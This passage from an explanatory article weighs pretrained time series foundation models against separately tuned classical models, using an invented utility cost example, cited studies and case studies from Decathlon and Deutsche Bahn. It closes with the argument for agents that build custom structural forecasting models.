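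Chronos-2 also has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use it commercially without a fee. Licences differ between models, so a firm should check the terms before building on one. Hyndman also points to drawbacks such as dependence on a hosting vendor and forecasts that are hard to explain. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA largely avoid both.

The larger saving is in people's time. Suppose a utility forecasts demand at 500 substations and updates the forecasts every 15 minutes. The largest Timestral would need 70 seconds of each quarter-hour, so one server is enough. Suppose also that its forecast errors cost 3% more than those of 500 separately tuned models. The yearly figures below are invented:

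| Yearly cost | 500 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors | €1,000,000 | €1,030,000 |
| Engineers' time | €70,000 | €25,000 |
| Computing | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| Total | €1,071,000 | €1,057,000 |

The shared model is less accurate, but it saves €44,000 on upkeep and is €14,000 cheaper overall. It remains the better choice unless its errors cost over 4.4% more than the separate models'. If errors cost the utility €5 million a year, the same 3% difference would come to €150,000, and the separate models would be cheaper. The separate models would also be more attractive if they were simple statistical models that software can refit overnight with little supervision.

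The utility can't assume that the accuracy gap will be 3%, or even that the same model will be more accurate. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared six pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 datasets. The best zero-shot model beat the best fully trained classical method on 18 of them. On one set of monthly series, the best zero-shot model did much worse, with a MASE of 2.06 against ARIMA's 0.60. Jerome and Simon didn't tune the classical methods, so the count of 18 may overstate the pretrained models' advantage.

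Jerome and Simon also tried to predict from a dataset's length, seasonality and noise whether classical methods would catch up, and how soon. Their classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing that the foundation model would stay ahead. They recommend a pilot that trains the classical methods on 5% to 10% of the data. Their experiment took about four hours on one graphics card and an hour on an ordinary processor, so the computing for a pilot costs very little.

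After launch, someone has to keep checking the forecasts, for example by simply counting how often outcomes fall outside the 80% range. In 50 independent forecasts there should be about 10 misses, and 16 or more would happen by chance only 3% of the time. With 500 substations, about 15 will have that many by chance, so the engineers should look for a sudden rise in that number. A shared model can also go wrong everywhere at once, for instance after an upgrade, so it makes sense to run the old version alongside the new one for a few weeks.

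### Which firms use them

The best-documented user is the sports retailer Decathlon. *How Decathlon runs demand forecasting at scale with Chronos-2*, a post by Amazon's cloud business AWS and the retailer, explains why Decathlon replaced a system that needed weekly retraining and extra engineering for each new region. Decathlon first tested several foundation models against that system on its own sales data, with forecasts from 101 dates over nearly two years.

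This is good evidence that a large firm switched after a serious test, but weaker evidence about the model's accuracy. AWS sells the hosting. The test period also ended in autumn 2024, a year before Chronos-2 came out, so indirect leakage may have inflated its measured accuracy.

AWS's *How Deutsche Bahn redefines forecasting using Chronos models* presents the German railway as another user. The post also advertises Chronos-Bolt on an AWS marketplace, where customers can deploy it themselves. The marketplace listing and the tens of millions of downloads that Jerome and Simon mention for the Chronos family show that the models are easy to get, but not how many firms act on the forecasts.

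The 2026 database tutorial by Zhang and colleagues, several of them at AWS, lists case studies from three of Amazon's data services, DynamoDB, Athena and Redshift, where forecasts help to add computing capacity before demand rises. The tutorial attributes these gains to forecasting in general, and firms were forecasting server load long before foundation models, so these cases too are easy to over-read as evidence for such models. It treats building pretrained models into database queries as a research direction.

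Makers' descriptions also need careful reading. Amazon Science's *Introducing Chronos-2* calls the model viable "as is" in production, which is a claim about suitability. Mistral illustrates what a plant could do by describing one where Timestral monitors the pumps and a language model investigates its alarms. None of this evidence comes close to BERT's record in Google Search.

### The case for agents that build custom models

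A forecaster who writes as shako expects the whole approach to lose. shako (2026), in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, draws on work at the Federal Reserve, in Amazon's supply chain and at the payments company Stripe. The prediction is that general AI agents will study each forecasting problem and then fit something close to a structural model, meaning one with a separate, readable term for each cause. For the town's grid, that might be:

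demand = trend + daily cycle + effect of hot weather + the factory's load

If the agent reads that the factory will close in March, it can set the last term to zero from that date. A model that uses only past demand can't account for the closure in advance.

shako's main argument is that time series contain little for a large network to learn. Beating seasonal naive by about a third, after training on millions of series, suggests to shako that there isn't much left to find. Benchmarks also consist of series that someone thought worth collecting and cleaning, so success on them may show only that well-behaved series resemble each other. In production, by shako's account, running a few standard models was never enough, and foundation models at best replace some of the tricks for catching bad forecasts.

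In *Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that "time series" is only a format, like a table, and that finance and fluid flow have too little in common for one model to handle both. They also offer a proof that a model with only past values can't predict a shift caused by an intervention. That fits the milling machine, where the planned controls mattered far more than the history. The proof doesn't cover models that accept planned inputs. Most of the newest models do accept them, but they often make too little use of them.

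The accuracy argument is the weaker part of shako's case. Seasonal naive is the wrong baseline for judging a breakthrough, and on public data the newest models now beat good trained networks by about a fifth. The best reply, though, is Hyndman's point about operations. A firm adopts a shared model largely to stop maintaining hundreds of separate ones, and an agent that builds a custom model for every series would bring that work back.

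Whether that matters depends on what the agent costs. If the agent cut the cost of engineers' time for the utility's 500 separate models from €70,000 to €20,000, the models' total cost would fall to €1,021,000, below the shared model's €1,057,000. But someone would still have to check 500 sets of assumptions, and an agent that misreads a closure notice could do more damage than a slightly worse average forecast.

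The two approaches can also work together. *Beyond Model-Centric Prediction* (2026) proposes agents that plan a forecast, use tools and learn from the results, and a foundation model could be one of those tools. The agent could use it for the 480 ordinary substations and build structural models for the 20 where a factory or a furnace drives demand. But in an early attempt in *FactoryBench*, the language model did worse after it copied a forecaster's answers without checking them.
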